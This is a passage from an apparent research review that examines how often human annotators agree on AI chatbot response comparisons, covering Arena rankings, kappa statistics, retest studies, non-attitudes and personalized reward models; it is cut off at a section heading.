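| MT-bench, with expert annotators | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The top two models in Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4. One of them stayed in second place because of votes it lost to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have an unusually large effect on the fitted scores. When a model expected to win 95% of the time loses, its score falls almost twice as much as it would after a loss to an equal opponent.

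This result doesn't show that the votes were unreliable. If two candidates in an election are one vote apart, removing two ballots can change the winner, even if every voter was certain. Similarly, a close ranking in the basketball data doesn't mean that referees recorded the scores badly. Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, and losing two votes at random would almost never matter.

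The researchers suggest that MT-bench's rankings are harder to overturn because it has expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions. That may be right, but MT-bench also compares only six models. The wider gap between its top two models could explain some of the difference, since the researchers found that a ranking is easier to overturn when the scores are close.

### Close models can produce clear comparisons

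Two models can each win half the time because their responses are all nearly equal in quality, or because each writes much better answers to half of the prompts. A reward model could predict only about 50% of the votes in the first case and nearly all of them in the second. The small leads at the top of Arena's ranking therefore don't show that the individual comparisons were close.

Predictions of individual votes provide some evidence of how close the comparisons are. LMArena's 2024 *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* tested how well AI systems could predict 16,038 votes on responses from 20 then-leading models. On difficult prompts, the best predictor, a group of AI judges, was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a naive rule based on length and 56.6% for the weakest reward model.

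The best achievable accuracy on those votes must be at least about as high as the best result. If score gaps are normally distributed, a ceiling of 68.6% requires the gaps to have a standard deviation of about 1.1, or 195 points on Arena's scale. Arena's first and tenth models are only 26 points apart today. The models in the benchmark were older and probably further apart, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that two responses often differ in quality much more than the models that wrote them differ on average.

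How much higher the ceiling is remains unknown because each pair of responses has only one vote. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes in its description of a large Arena dataset that visitors' prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. In LMArena's benchmark, 6,120 people cast the 16,038 votes, an average of fewer than three each, which is too few to learn much about any one person's tastes.

Arena's visitors also differ from paid annotators. They are volunteers who write their own prompts, so they don't have to guess what someone else wanted, which should make their choices more consistent. But nobody trains them or checks their work, and a visitor who is trying out chatbots may ask easier questions than someone with a real problem to solve. Close calls could therefore be more or less common on Arena than in the private data that developers use for training.

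## Studies in which several people judge the same pair

When researchers show several people the same pairs of responses, any two people typically agree on between half and four-fifths of the pairs. Much of that range comes from differences in task design and in how researchers count ties, so a higher rate doesn't always mean that annotators were more careful or had clearer preferences.

### Agreement rates since 2019

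The oldest figures come from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), in which people picked the best of four texts. The researchers and their hired annotators made the same choice only 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), annotators chose between two summaries. The researchers worked more closely with them than in the earlier study, explaining their own choices while training the annotators and keeping only annotators who agreed with them often enough.

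Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead chose crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the chatbot, and found lower agreement. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, recruited 58 expert annotators for MT-bench, mostly graduate students. These studies are dated because the responses came from models much weaker than today's.

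Recent studies cover a wider range of tasks. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave graduate students deliberately general instructions for judging 720 pairs from Anthropic's public data. *TaP* (2025) covers 300 pairs written by two different models. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. *Whose Gold?* analyzes MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair.

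| Study | Task | Who is compared | Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | Annotator and researcher | Left out | 73% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Chatbot responses | Crowdworker and researcher | No tie option | About 63% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rankings of 4–9 responses | Two annotators | Unclear | 73% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | Chatbot answers | Two experts | Counted as a third answer | 63% |
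| Same data | | | Left out | 81% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Chatbot responses | Two students | Counted as a third answer | 59% |
| Same data | | | Counted as agreeing with any answer | 81% |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Responses from two models | Two annotators | Unclear | Nearly 80% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026 | Persuasive arguments | Two annotators | No ties | 56% |
| *Whose Gold?*, 2026 | MultiPref responses | Two experts | Counted as a third answer | 50% |
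| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | AI-generated designs | Two designers | No tie option | 58% |

The annotators whose choices trained InstructGPT's reward model agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. The best achievable accuracy is at least as high as the agreement rate, so if the pairs were similar, the model's 69.6% accuracy in predicting new annotators' choices was at least three points below the best achievable.

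Stiennon and colleagues also found that a single annotator agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, while the majority choice of three annotators agreed 77% of the time. Extra votes don't help on pairs where people are unanimous or evenly split, so many of the pairs must have been in between. If annotators and researchers had the same preference probabilities, the two figures put the best achievable accuracy at roughly 80–82%. The single-annotator figure alone would allow anything from 72% to 83%.

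### Why the rates are hard to compare

Researchers often repeat that human annotators agree 60–75% of the time. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, cites this range and concludes that at least 25% of the labels are noise. *TaP* compares its own agreement rate favorably with the same range.

The low end of the range may come from a different task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves about 60% of the time when they chose among four texts. That is 47% of the way from chance (25%) to perfect agreement. With two options, the same proportion would give 73% agreement, which is also how often Stiennon and colleagues agreed among themselves.

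At 75% agreement, by the bounds given earlier, choices of the less popular response would make up between 15% and 25% of labels. Some of those choices will reflect real differences in taste, so 75% agreement does not mean that at least 25% of labels are noise.

Ties can change the agreement rate even more than the number of options does. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students answered "no preference" 20% of the time. The study's published rates imply that when both students stated a preference, they agreed about 72% of the time. The same judgments therefore give an agreement rate of 59%, 72% or 81%, depending on how researchers count ties.

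Many recorded disagreements are between a tie and a choice rather than between opposite choices. The vote counts of Zheng and colleagues imply that this was true of about two-thirds of them. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) gives a similar figure, 63%, for five people who judged 120 pairs of answers. When two of these people both picked a side, they agreed on roughly 84% of pairs, if each side won about equally often. (The researchers had left out a sixth person, who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves.)

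People also differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Two experts with the same impression of a pair may give different answers because one treats a small difference as a tie. Experts who declared more ties also agreed less with the consensus.

The agreement rate also depends on which responses the researchers pair up. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model. They agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model and the other from a person. But a larger difference between two models' average quality doesn't guarantee more agreement. In *Whose Gold?*, experts and crowdworkers gave different majority labels on 48% of the pairs from models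 close in quality and 51% of the pairs from models far apart in quality.

### What kappa corrects and what it can hide

Many papers report Cohen's kappa instead of a raw rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two annotators would match if they answered at random, each giving every answer as often as they actually did. With two equally common answers it is 50%, so the 56% agreement in *STATe-of-Thoughts* gives a kappa of 0.12. The paper reports 0.118 for Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure for larger groups of annotators.

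This correction makes kappa very sensitive to how often each answer occurs. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators who checked test materials agreed 97.75% of the time on one question. Both chose the same answer almost every time, so they would have agreed 97.77% of the time by chance, and kappa was −0.01. This wasn't a preference task, but the same thing could happen with preference pairs if the better response is nearly always in the same position.

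Datasets with strength ratings usually come with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. Suppose the scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). If two people answer −1 and 1, they prefer different responses and produce contradictory labels for a reward model. The weighted kappa gives this disagreement the same penalty as answers of 1 and 3, where both people prefer the second response.

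Filtering has an even larger effect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected three to five votes on each HelpSteer2 pair, using this scale without a tie option, and found a weighted kappa of 0.489. They then kept the three most similar votes on each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also removing pairs whose average vote rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

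Removing disagreements before measuring agreement makes agreement look high. If three annotators picked from the six options at random, this filter would discard 72% of their pairs, and kappa on the remaining pairs would be about 0.83. The real annotators were clearly not guessing, because the filter discarded only 10% of their pairs. But their kappa after filtering, 0.843, is barely higher than guessing would have produced, so it is weak evidence of how well they agreed.

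Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used the same procedure on more than 40,000 pairs and reported a kappa of 0.890. Kappa was lowest, at 0.857, for prompts in languages other than English. The annotators for those prompts came from a different company and gave fewer strong ratings. Kappa compares disagreement with the overall spread of the ratings, so it can be lower for this group even if its members disagreed by no more points than the others.

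Published kappas for HelpSteer2 range from 0.39 to 0.88, depending on how agreement is measured. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports 0.465 for ratings of how helpful single responses were, and 0.706 after reviewers had checked each rating at least twice. *Diverging Preferences* reports 0.389 for preferences calculated from the difference between the two responses' ratings, including pairs that the public release had left out.

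### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and measured how common it was. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Strong preferences in both directions were slightly more common in HelpSteer2, at 15% of all pairs compared with 11% in MultiPref, even though HelpSteer2 had less disagreement overall.

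These percentages depend on how many annotators judge each pair, because each extra annotator might disagree with the others. If 88% of people preferred one response in every pair and the rest preferred the other, four annotators would still disagree on 40% of pairs. So the 39% for MultiPref doesn't mean that people were almost evenly divided on 39% of its pairs.

The researchers grouped the disagreements under ten causes. A pair could have more than one, and the average was about 1.6.

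| Cause | What annotators may have disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | What the prompt was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake was noticeable or serious | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing was better | 14% | 22% |
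| Two refusals | Which way of declining was better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether a refusal on safety grounds was right | 16% | 0% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should have said it couldn't do the task | 4% | 4% |

Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets, but the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers developed the list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each, with the moderate agreement mentioned earlier. With a sample of 50, a share of 38% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals account for a much larger share there.

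The researchers inferred these causes from the texts. Changing how people judge and checking whether they disagree less gives more convincing evidence. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, 69.00% when they judged only helpfulness, and 66.53% when they judged only safety. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference was therefore probably about how to weigh helpfulness against safety, but most of it remained when people judged each separately.

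Quan ran a similar test on 200 pairs of creative texts, split at random into two sets. Annotators who first scored five aspects, such as readability and logic, agreed more often in their final choices than those who chose straight away. This suggests that some disagreement comes from people noticing different things, although the two methods were tested on different pairs, with only about 100 for each.

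Discussion can remove even more disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Zheng and colleagues showed people the judgment of the AI model GPT-4 when it differed from their own. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Those willing to change may have overlooked something or had only a weak preference, but they may also have been deferring to the AI. Similarly, researchers who discuss a comparison may agree on a rule without coming to share the same taste.

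The way researchers ask the question can also affect which pairs people disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students compare responses in pairs and rate them one at a time. Only about a quarter of the responses with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few examples are ambiguous under every design. But with two annotators, chance could produce much of this result. Two people agree half the time on a pair that splits opinion evenly, so they might disagree about it in one format and agree in the other.

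Differences between groups of annotators are another possible cause. MultiPref's experts had a graduate degree in the relevant subject, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, while its crowdworkers didn't need one. *Whose Gold?* looked at 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. With the other pairs included, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for resolving split votes.

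Chance alone could explain the 9.2%. If every expert and every crowdworker chose the more popular response 80% of the time, the two groups would prefer opposite responses on 11% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. To show that experts' tastes differ from crowdworkers', researchers would need to find more disagreement between the groups than between randomly mixed pairs of annotators.

### Five designers on every pair

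*TASTE*, the dataset of AI-generated designs from Zhu and colleagues, has larger panels than most. Two panels of five professional designers judged images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. For every prompt, each designer compared all six possible pairs of images and had to pick one image from each pair. The researchers converted each designer's choices into a ranking of the four images and took the votes from those rankings.

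The table shows how often the five designers split each way, and what the splits imply about agreement.

| Split | Share of pairs | Two designers agree | One designer matches the majority of all five | One designer matches the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| All pairs | 100% | 58% | 74% | 60% |
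| Five people flipping coins | | 50% | 69% | 50% |

In the last column, a 2–2 tie counts as half a match. When the designers split 3–2 on a pair, each of the three in the majority scores half a match because the other four are tied, and each of the two in the minority scores zero because the other four favor the other image 3–1. The average is therefore 30%.

As explained earlier, the 74% that Zhu and colleagues call the "single-rater ceiling" counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. The 58% and 60% are new calculations from their published splits. Five people flipping coins would score 68.75% by the ceiling's formula, so the designers' 74.1% is only about five points better than chance. (One of the paper's tables gives 62.5% for random votes, but the probabilities in its appendix give 68.75%.)

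The correction makes their preference model look better. The model matched the panel majority on 61.1% of pairs, which they describe as 13 points below the ceiling, but it does about as well as a designer when compared with the 60% in the last column. The two targets differ slightly, since the model had to predict the majority of five votes and the designer the majority of four. If designers vote independently and come from the same population, the splits imply that a sixth designer would match the majority of five about 61–62% of the time, which is still level with the model.

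Matching a typical designer is a low standard, because a designer's own choice varies partly by chance. The full set of splits puts the limit on accuracy in predicting individual designers' votes between about 63% and 69%, so the 69% given earlier is the upper end of the range. For predicting the majority of five, the limit is between 70% and 81%. The trained model therefore has room to improve, mostly on the clear pairs. It was right on only 65% of the pairs where all five designers agreed, compared with 60% of the rest.

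Two designers agreed about 55% of the time on color harmony and about 61% of the time on whether an image showed the text the prompt asked for, which is closer to a matter of fact. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew groups of five from older datasets. Their results imply that two people agree about 57% of the time on sushi, 61% on movies and 65% on the quality of photo-style AI images.

### What majority cycles can rule out

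Zhu and colleagues argue that designers share a weak common taste and differ mostly because of noise, rather than dividing into camps with opposing tastes. Their evidence is how rarely the majority votes formed the circles described earlier. They expect opposing camps to produce more circles than random votes would, and a shared taste to produce fewer. The rate was below the 21% expected from random votes on all nine criteria, and significantly below it on four. They conclude that training separate models for different camps would not help.

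However, a low rate of circles is weak evidence against a population with two opposed camps, because circles need at least three different rankings. If every designer belongs to one of two camps, each with its own fixed ranking, at least three of the five share a ranking, and the majority follows that ranking on every pair.

Circles also cannot show whether disagreement comes from noise or from stable individual tastes. If each designer had a lasting personal ranking that differed somewhat from the average, one set of choices from each of them could look exactly the same as choices from designers who share one ranking and waver around it. In the comparison data, groups of five formed circles on 11% of the sushi samples and 15% of the movie samples, also below the rate for random votes. If a rate below random meant that designers had no lasting differences in taste, it would mean the same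 for people's tastes in sushi and movies, which is hard to believe.

*TASTE* also hints at lasting differences between designers. In one panel, the pair of designers who disagreed most included the same designer on all five criteria. In the other panel, it included the same designer on three of the four criteria. These two designers may have had unusual but firm tastes, or they may have judged less carefully. Asking them to repeat the same comparisons would help show which.

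## Studies in which the same person judges twice

In a retest, one person judges the same pair again. This is the most direct way to separate taste from within-person variation, because the person, the responses and the instructions stay the same. Few researchers have run retests on AI responses, and their samples are small.

### How memory inflates consistency

An annotator who remembers their first choice may repeat it without judging the pair again. Suppose people would repeat 70% of their choices if they judged every pair afresh, but they remember and copy 30% of their first answers. Their measured self-agreement is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%. If two different people agree 60% of the time, the taste-share formula gives 48% with the inflated figure of 79%, compared with 25% with the true figure of 70%.

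A longer interval between judgments weakens people's memory of their first answer, but it also gives them time to change their minds permanently. *Consistency is Key* found 56 papers that reported self-agreement. Fifteen of them didn't give enough detail to work out the interval, and most of the others repeated items in the same session. Two compared several intervals, and in both, consistency fell as the interval grew. Either fading memory or real changes of mind would produce this pattern.

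*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoided the problem by giving the reversed version of each pair to a different annotator, but that mixes within-person variation with differences in taste between annotators.

### Repeated choices between chatbot responses

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one of the answers drew on personal information they had supplied. Ten participants repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. The confidence intervals in the table were calculated for this report.

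| First answer | Same response preferred again | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41–74% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 57–77% |

These intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if the comparisons were independent, and someone who is careless on one pair is probably careless on others. With a correlation of just 0.1 between one person's results, the 75 repeats would carry as much information as about 45 independent ones, and the interval for the overall rate would widen to 53–80%. Measuring the rate to within three points would take about 930 independent repeats.

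Strong preferences looked more stable than slight ones, as the theory predicts, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

The choice of pairs probably made people look more consistent than they would be on ordinary data. The researchers used an AI model to pick pairs that differed substantially, and all 75 began with a stated preference, so the retest left out many close comparisons.

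The treatment of ties had the opposite effect, making people look less consistent, because a repeat answered "about the same" counted as a change. In the main dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. If the same share of repeats were ties, people reversed their choice only 14% of the time. If they had been forced to choose and had split evenly on those pairs, they would have matched their first choice about 77% of the time.

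*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a small retest in which people judged how similar two AI responses were, rather than which one they preferred. After a long delay, and with the order of the responses reversed, they gave the same overall similarity rating in 16 of 24 cases. The average change implies that the other eight ratings each moved by one point on a five-point scale. A shift that small hardly matters for a similarity rating, but it could reverse a preference between two responses that a person finds almost equally good.

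### Retests of other kinds of label

Larger retests exist for tasks in which people label one text at a time. In *Consistency is Key*, 16 annotators labeled 50 texts for each of four tasks and relabeled them two weeks later. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports results for 22 people who judged whether 96 texts were hateful and repeated the task two to eight weeks later. The last column of the table applies the taste-share formula to the published rates.

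| Task | Two people agree | One person repeats their label | Disagreement due to lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |
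| Hate speech | 64.2% | 74.5% | 29% |

In every task, at least two-thirds of the disagreement between people would also have appeared if one person had answered twice. The raw rates for the first four tasks are probably lower than they would be on ordinary texts, because the researchers picked texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

The logic task has the largest share of lasting differences, though it has little to do with taste. Its annotators probably read the instructions differently and stuck to their readings. Two researchers also tried to judge from the texts alone which were subjective and which were ambiguous. They often disagreed, and their final labels did not predict how consistent annotators would be. This is another reason to doubt that causes can be inferred from the texts.

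Memory seems to have mattered little in the hate-speech study. Half the texts switched between English and German in the second round, and people were slightly more consistent on those (77%) than on the texts that stayed in the same language (72%).

Individuals' self-agreement ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Someone who answered at random would match about half the time, so the person at 20% may have confused the two answer options, whose order the researchers had shuffled. Without this person, the average would be 77%. The group's majority label was much more consistent than individual labels, matching in 88% of cases.

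Illustrating the taste-share formula for preference comparisons requires combining studies. Suppose two people agree 63% of the time, as in the data of Bai and colleagues, and one person agrees with themselves 68% of the time, as in the chatbot retest. Taste differences then account for 1 − 0.32/0.37 = 14% of the disagreement. Across the 57–77% confidence interval for self-agreement, the share ranges from zero to 38%. The two rates come from different people, different responses and different rules about ties, so the 14% only illustrates the formula and is not an estimate.

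### Opinions that form when someone asks

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed a survey that had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered more or less at random. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes.

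That 65% rate is close to the 68% in the chatbot retest, but neither figure shows that people lack opinions. If 30% of people had firm views and the rest tossed a coin, 65% would give the same answer twice. The rate would also be about 65% if everyone had a moderate leaning and took their usual side 77% of the time. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague survey questions could also make people with steady views look unstable.

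Choices can be unstable even when money is at stake. In a 1994 experiment by the economists John Hey and Chris Orme, people chose between the same pairs of gambles on two different days, and about a quarter of the choices changed.

People may construct a preference when asked for it, which falls between having a settled preference and having none. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found with Sarah Lichtenstein that people may choose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they rejected. They also cite John Zaller's account of political opinion, which implies that someone will choose the short necklace answer 70% of the time if 70% of their considerations favor it and one consideration comes to mind each time.

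Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a choice made 75% of the time can reflect a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. They worry more about answers that reflect no preference or that depend on features a model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of a question.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice is misreported. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain the choice. People did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected.

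Participants could miss a swap and still have a preference, since the page no longer showed both responses and they had no reason to suspect a trick. Nine people who hadn't objected to any of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The experiment shows that people can defend a choice they never made, but it doesn't measure how often they would change a real one, because Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again.

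### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, both on roughly 100-point scales. The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms. One person scored the same offer of help, given in reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100.

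A person's ratings can change over time even if their preferences between responses don't. Someone who scores every response 20 points higher on Friday than on Monday would still choose the same response from each pair.

The PRISM percentage is also doubtful. The paper gives an average difference of 23.7 points across the 683 pairs. That average would require the 136 inconsistent pairs to differ by at least 59 points on average, yet the 44 that the researchers examined in detail differed by 35. An appendix reports an inconsistency rate of 54.9% for a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs. But PRISM participants scored several models' answers to the same prompt, so many of those pairs probably contain different answers, which people have good reason to score differently. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical prompts and responses.

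The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers considered the prompts in three pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful, for example because it asked for students' personal details and not only their grades. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, people did rate that prompt as clearly more harmful.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test. On those pairs, 29% of scores differed by more than 15 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The group's average also differed by 15 points between the two versions, so the wording had a shared effect on people's ratings, in addition to any random variation.

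In each of the 44 PRISM cases, the prompt, responses and models were the same both times. The researchers classified the causes of the inconsistency as non-attitudes in 57% of cases, constructed preferences in 32%, errors such as misreading in 9%, and a real but unsettled view in one case. They had chosen all 44 because the answers were inconsistent, so the percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ordinary answers. They also made the classifications themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because of that rule.

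Some of these cases may not be retests. After the opening turn of a conversation, PRISM showed people two responses from the same model side by side, and a model sometimes writes the same text twice.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how annotator inconsistency affects safety judgments in PluriHarms. They compared the spread of each person's ratings within one type of harm with the spread in random samples of that person's ratings, and treated a wide spread within a type as inconsistency. The more consistent half of annotators by this measure rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the others flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

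But this measure doesn't use repeated judgments. A careful annotator who separates mild from severe requests will have a wide spread, while someone who rates them all at 95 will look very consistent. The flips may therefore reflect a difference between strict and lenient judges. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The appendix reports 17 flipped verdicts when only the more consistent half judged and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 17 would be 11% of PluriHarms's 150 prompts, while the two counts together would be about 19%, close to the 18.6% figure.

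Ghafouri and colleagues also answer several objections, including that a richer statistical model, with separate terms for each annotator and item, could account for the inconsistency. They reply that different causes need different remedies. Developers should discard an answer that has no preference behind it, but they should write a better question if the answer depends on wording.

Another objection, that errors cancel out in a large dataset, holds for random errors but not for errors that lean in one direction. The 13-point gap between annotators, cited in support of this point, is weak evidence because it relies on the spread measure. The shift in average ratings between the two reactor prompts is better evidence.

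Stricter screening would fix the inconsistency if carelessness were the cause. The researchers argue against that explanation because inconsistency remained among people who passed attention checks, and it varied with content and wording. However, someone can pass a check and still skim other items, and the researchers themselves say that in some of the 44 cases the annotator probably didn't read the response.

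To limit cost, they suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and 15–20 repeats per annotator. This would give a useful average for a large dataset but a much less precise figure for each annotator, since a consistency of 75% measured from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 19 points. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are or how much they affect finished models, and that human feedback may become less important as developers rely more on tasks with checkable answers.

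### The magic barrier

Designers of recommender systems, which predict how much a person will like a film or product, have long known that people change their ratings. In 2004 Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues used the term "magic barrier" for the limit that this variation puts on the accuracy of predictions.

Retests can be used to estimate the barrier, which is the lowest error a system can reach when predicting a person's ratings. Suppose a person's ratings of a film vary independently around a stable average with standard deviation σ. The best prediction is that average, and its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is σ. The typical difference between two ratings by the same person is √2 × σ, because both ratings vary. Dividing the typical retest difference by √2 therefore gives the barrier.

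In a 2009 study by Xavier Amatriain and colleagues, people rated the same films three times, and the typical difference between two rounds was 0.56 to 0.82 stars on a five-star scale. Even the best possible predictor of these ratings would therefore have a typical error of 0.39 to 0.58 stars. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, ended the same year, and the winner's typical error was 0.86 stars. If the contest's users were about as consistent as the people in the study, variation in their own ratings accounted for between a fifth and just under half of the winner's squared error.

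For pairwise comparisons, the equivalent ceiling is the best accuracy a reward model could reach if given each person's probability of choosing each response. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the 73.9% retest rate. But by the earlier bounds, that retest rate allows a ceiling as high as 85%, and the upper end of its confidence interval allows 91%. Better information about the person choosing could therefore still improve the model's accuracy substantially.

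## Experiments that tell the model who is judging

Few studies have asked people to judge the same pair twice, but researchers can also look for lasting tastes by comparing two reward models. They train one on everyone's choices, train the other on the same choices plus information about the annotator, and test both on new choices. If a person's earlier choices help to predict their later ones, part of that person's disagreement with other people was stable and not noise.

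A difference between annotators only has to last from the training choices to the test choices to show up in these experiments. If an annotator made both sets of choices in one sitting, a temporary bad mood or an odd reading of the instructions would look like personal taste.

A personalized model may also beat a pooled model because the pooled model was badly designed or had too little data. The fairest comparison uses the same model with and without the personal information. Accuracy above the maximum possible for any model that doesn't know who is judging would be stronger proof that the information helps.

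A failure to gain proves less. Suppose half of a population picks the shorter response 70% of the time and the other half picks the longer one 70% of the time. A pooled model is right half the time. A personalized model could predict whichever length the person has chosen more often so far:

| Earlier choices by the same person | Accuracy on the next choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 5 | 63% |
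| 25 | 69% |
| Unlimited | 70% |

This is an easy case because people differ on one known feature. If they differ on twenty features that the model has to discover, five choices from each person may produce no gain, even if their tastes are firm.

### How a reward model can use the annotator's identity

Training a separate model for each person requires a lot of data from each person, so most designs use each person's data to help model the others. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, replace the reward model's single output with several numbers, called reward features. A person's score for a response is a weighted sum of these features. One feature might increase with the amount of detail in a response, and someone who likes the short necklace answer would have a negative weight on it.

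Training fits the features and every annotator's weights together, using the usual loss. For a new person, the features stay fixed and training fits only the weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar low-rank model, in which a few shared scores stand in for a full table of everyone's preferences. Each person's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so a new person's score is always a weighted average of scores learned from other people.

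Barreto and colleagues also derived a bound on how much a model's loss on its training data can differ from its loss on the whole population. With a fixed number of annotators, extra comparisons eventually stop tightening the bound because they provide no information about people outside the sample. For a fixed budget, the bound is tightest with one comparison from each of as many annotators as possible. But a single comparison reveals very little about a person's weights, so a personalized model needs some annotators to make many comparisons.

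Another design, from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), uses a network to summarize each user's comparisons as a list of numbers. The reward model receives this list along with each response. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the scores may vary over a much wider range for one user than for another. This can disrupt reinforcement learning that uses many people's scores at once.

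Developers can also sort people into groups by age, country or personality, though Bose and colleagues object that people within a group still differ. PAL, a method they tested, instead learns a few prototype users from the data. It treats each person as a mixture of the prototypes and scores a response by its distance from that person's ideal.

A developer can put a written description of the person judging in the prompt. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) generates such descriptions from users' past choices. On data from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, these descriptions significantly improved the predictions of language models acting as judges, but improved trained reward models only slightly.

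### Gains on choices by real people

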